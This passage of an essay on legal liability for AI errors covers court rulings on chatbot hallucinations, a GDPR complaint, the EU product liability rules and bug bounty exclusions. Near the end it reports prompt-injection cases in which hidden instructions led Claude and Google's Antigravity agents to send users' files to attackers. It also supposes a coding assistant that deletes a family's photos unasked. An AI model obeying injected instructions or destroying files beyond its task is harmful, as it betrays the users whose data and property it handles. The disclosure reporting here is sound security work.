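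According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court treated the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product, so the user had to show fault and harm. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the provider had met its duty of care by using the industry's common methods for improving accuracy and reminding users that answers might be wrong. These reminders appeared on the welcome page and in the user agreement, among other places.

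The court still set three requirements for warnings, according to an account on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The provider must explain that the content comes from AI and may be inaccurate, and it must put this notice where people will see it. When someone asks a professional question that affects personal safety or property, the provider must also give a conspicuous warning at the appropriate time and place. A notice on the welcome page was enough for a question about a campus address, but by the court's standard it would probably not be enough for one about a drug dose.

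### Why some warnings held

| Case | What could have alerted the user | Who complained | Did it help the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | General warnings, and replies about the limits of this request | The person the output described | Yes |
| Moffatt | A link to the correct rule | The user | No |
| Munich | Links to the sources | The company the output described | No |
| Hangzhou | General notices in several places | The user | Yes |

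The four cases come from four legal systems, and the two companies that won also faced plaintiffs who could show little or no harm, so any pattern is tentative. Still, the prominence of the warning seems to matter. Both successful defendants had put a warning in the product itself, while Air Canada and Google relied on users to discover the error by following links.

The warning's specificity probably mattered in Georgia. "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information" applies to every answer, so it gives a user no reason to doubt one answer more than another, whereas "I can't open that link" was a reason to doubt the summary that followed. Developers usually can't put this sort of warning in a model card, because they write the card before anyone has asked a question. They can at least list the kinds of questions on which the model fails most, and display a notice when a user asks one.

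Warnings are least convincing as an answer to people who could not act on them. Riehl could check the embezzlement claim, and the user in the Hangzhou case could look up the campus. The Munich publisher could only complain to Google about what strangers read in their search results, and it had already done so. The opposing party in a case with invented precedents is in much the same position.

### When the law requires accuracy

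Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals another way to challenge false output, but the Munich publisher could not use it because it does not protect companies. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as convicted of murdering two of his children. The crime was invented, but the answer also included true details, such as the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

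The GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. noyb argued that a notice about possible mistakes neither makes the data accurate nor corrects it. The false statement about the man stays the same even if readers are warned that something may be false. The true details made this worse, since anyone who knew him would have recognized them and might have believed the rest.

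By the time noyb complained, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and the chatbot no longer described the man as a murderer. But noyb was concerned that the false information might remain in the model even if users no longer saw it. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

If regulators accept noyb's argument, a disclosed error rate won't be a defense to this type of complaint. A developer could state truthfully that one answer in 1,000 about private individuals is false, and each person affected would still have a right to accurate data. But developers can't reliably correct a single fact in a model, so a strict reading of that right might require them to block all answers about many people.

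### Warnings under the EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Unlike the court in Hangzhou, it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take the product's labeling and instructions into account, so a warning can affect what people are entitled to expect. But according to the directive's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

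Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example deletes a family's only copies of their photos. The directive covers the loss of data that people don't use for work. The developer could point out that it had disclosed this behavior and even how often it occurs. A court would still have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect an assistant not to destroy files nobody asked it to touch. If so, the assistant is defective despite the disclosure.

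However, the warning could reduce what the developer owes. If the developer had clearly advised users to make a backup and the family ignored this, a court could treat the family as partly at fault and lower its compensation. This reduction doesn't apply when someone other than the harmed person ignored the warning. If the owner of a defective household robot disregards a safety instruction and the robot injures a visitor, the maker can't pay the visitor less because of the owner's mistake.

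The directive leaves out most of the harms described in this section. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not reputational damage or purely financial loss. Neither Walters nor the client of a lawyer who cited invented cases could claim under it, and companies can't claim at all.

### What company reporting programs turn away

Most complaints about AI models never reach a court. Developers pay outsiders to report security weaknesses, but the published rules of these programs exclude much of what people would call a model failure. The table shows terms that four companies published between 2023 and 2025.

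| Program | Model behavior it excluded | Where else people could report it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Jailbreaks, invented content and other problems with answers, unless they also had a verifiable effect on security | A feedback form for model behavior |
| Anthropic's security program | Jailbreaks and harmful answers | An email address for safety reports, and separate bounties for jailbreaks that work across many topics |
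| Google's AI bounty | Jailbreaks and other problems with the content of answers | Feedback tools in the product |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | Prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and invented output such as pretending to run code | Feedback tools in the product |

OpenAI explained that safety problems with a model are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Google gave a similar reason, and added that feedback from inside a product includes useful context, such as the model version. These are sensible reasons to send the reports to a different team.

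The exclusions depend on the type of problem, not on whether the developer has disclosed it, so even a new jailbreak would be out of scope. But the result for the person reporting it is much the same as under a documentation-based definition, because the company decides in advance that the behavior doesn't count. A feedback button also leaves no public record of whether the company agreed that something was wrong.

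AI agents can act on instructions hidden in the material they read, which makes it hard to distinguish a security weakness from a problem with a model's answers. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that an attacker could get Claude to send a user's private files to the attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, saying it was out of scope because it concerned model safety. The company had already described the risk in its documentation, which advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly.

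Rehberger argued that this was an ordinary security problem because an outsider could steal data. Five days after his report, Anthropic agreed that such reports were in scope and said it had closed his because of a process mistake. He got this result by persisting with the company that had rejected his report. The independent panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would have given him someone else to ask.

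A month later, Google released Antigravity, a tool in which AI agents write software. Google published a list of known issues that it would not reward people for reporting, including data theft through hidden instructions. The security firm PromptArmor found a way to carry out such a theft. Because Google had said it already knew of the risk, the firm skipped the usual private report and published its findings.

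Google's disclosure was accurate and more specific than most warnings that courts have considered. PromptArmor objected that users could do little with it. Google warned them about the danger while selling a product that lets them run several agents at once without watching each one.
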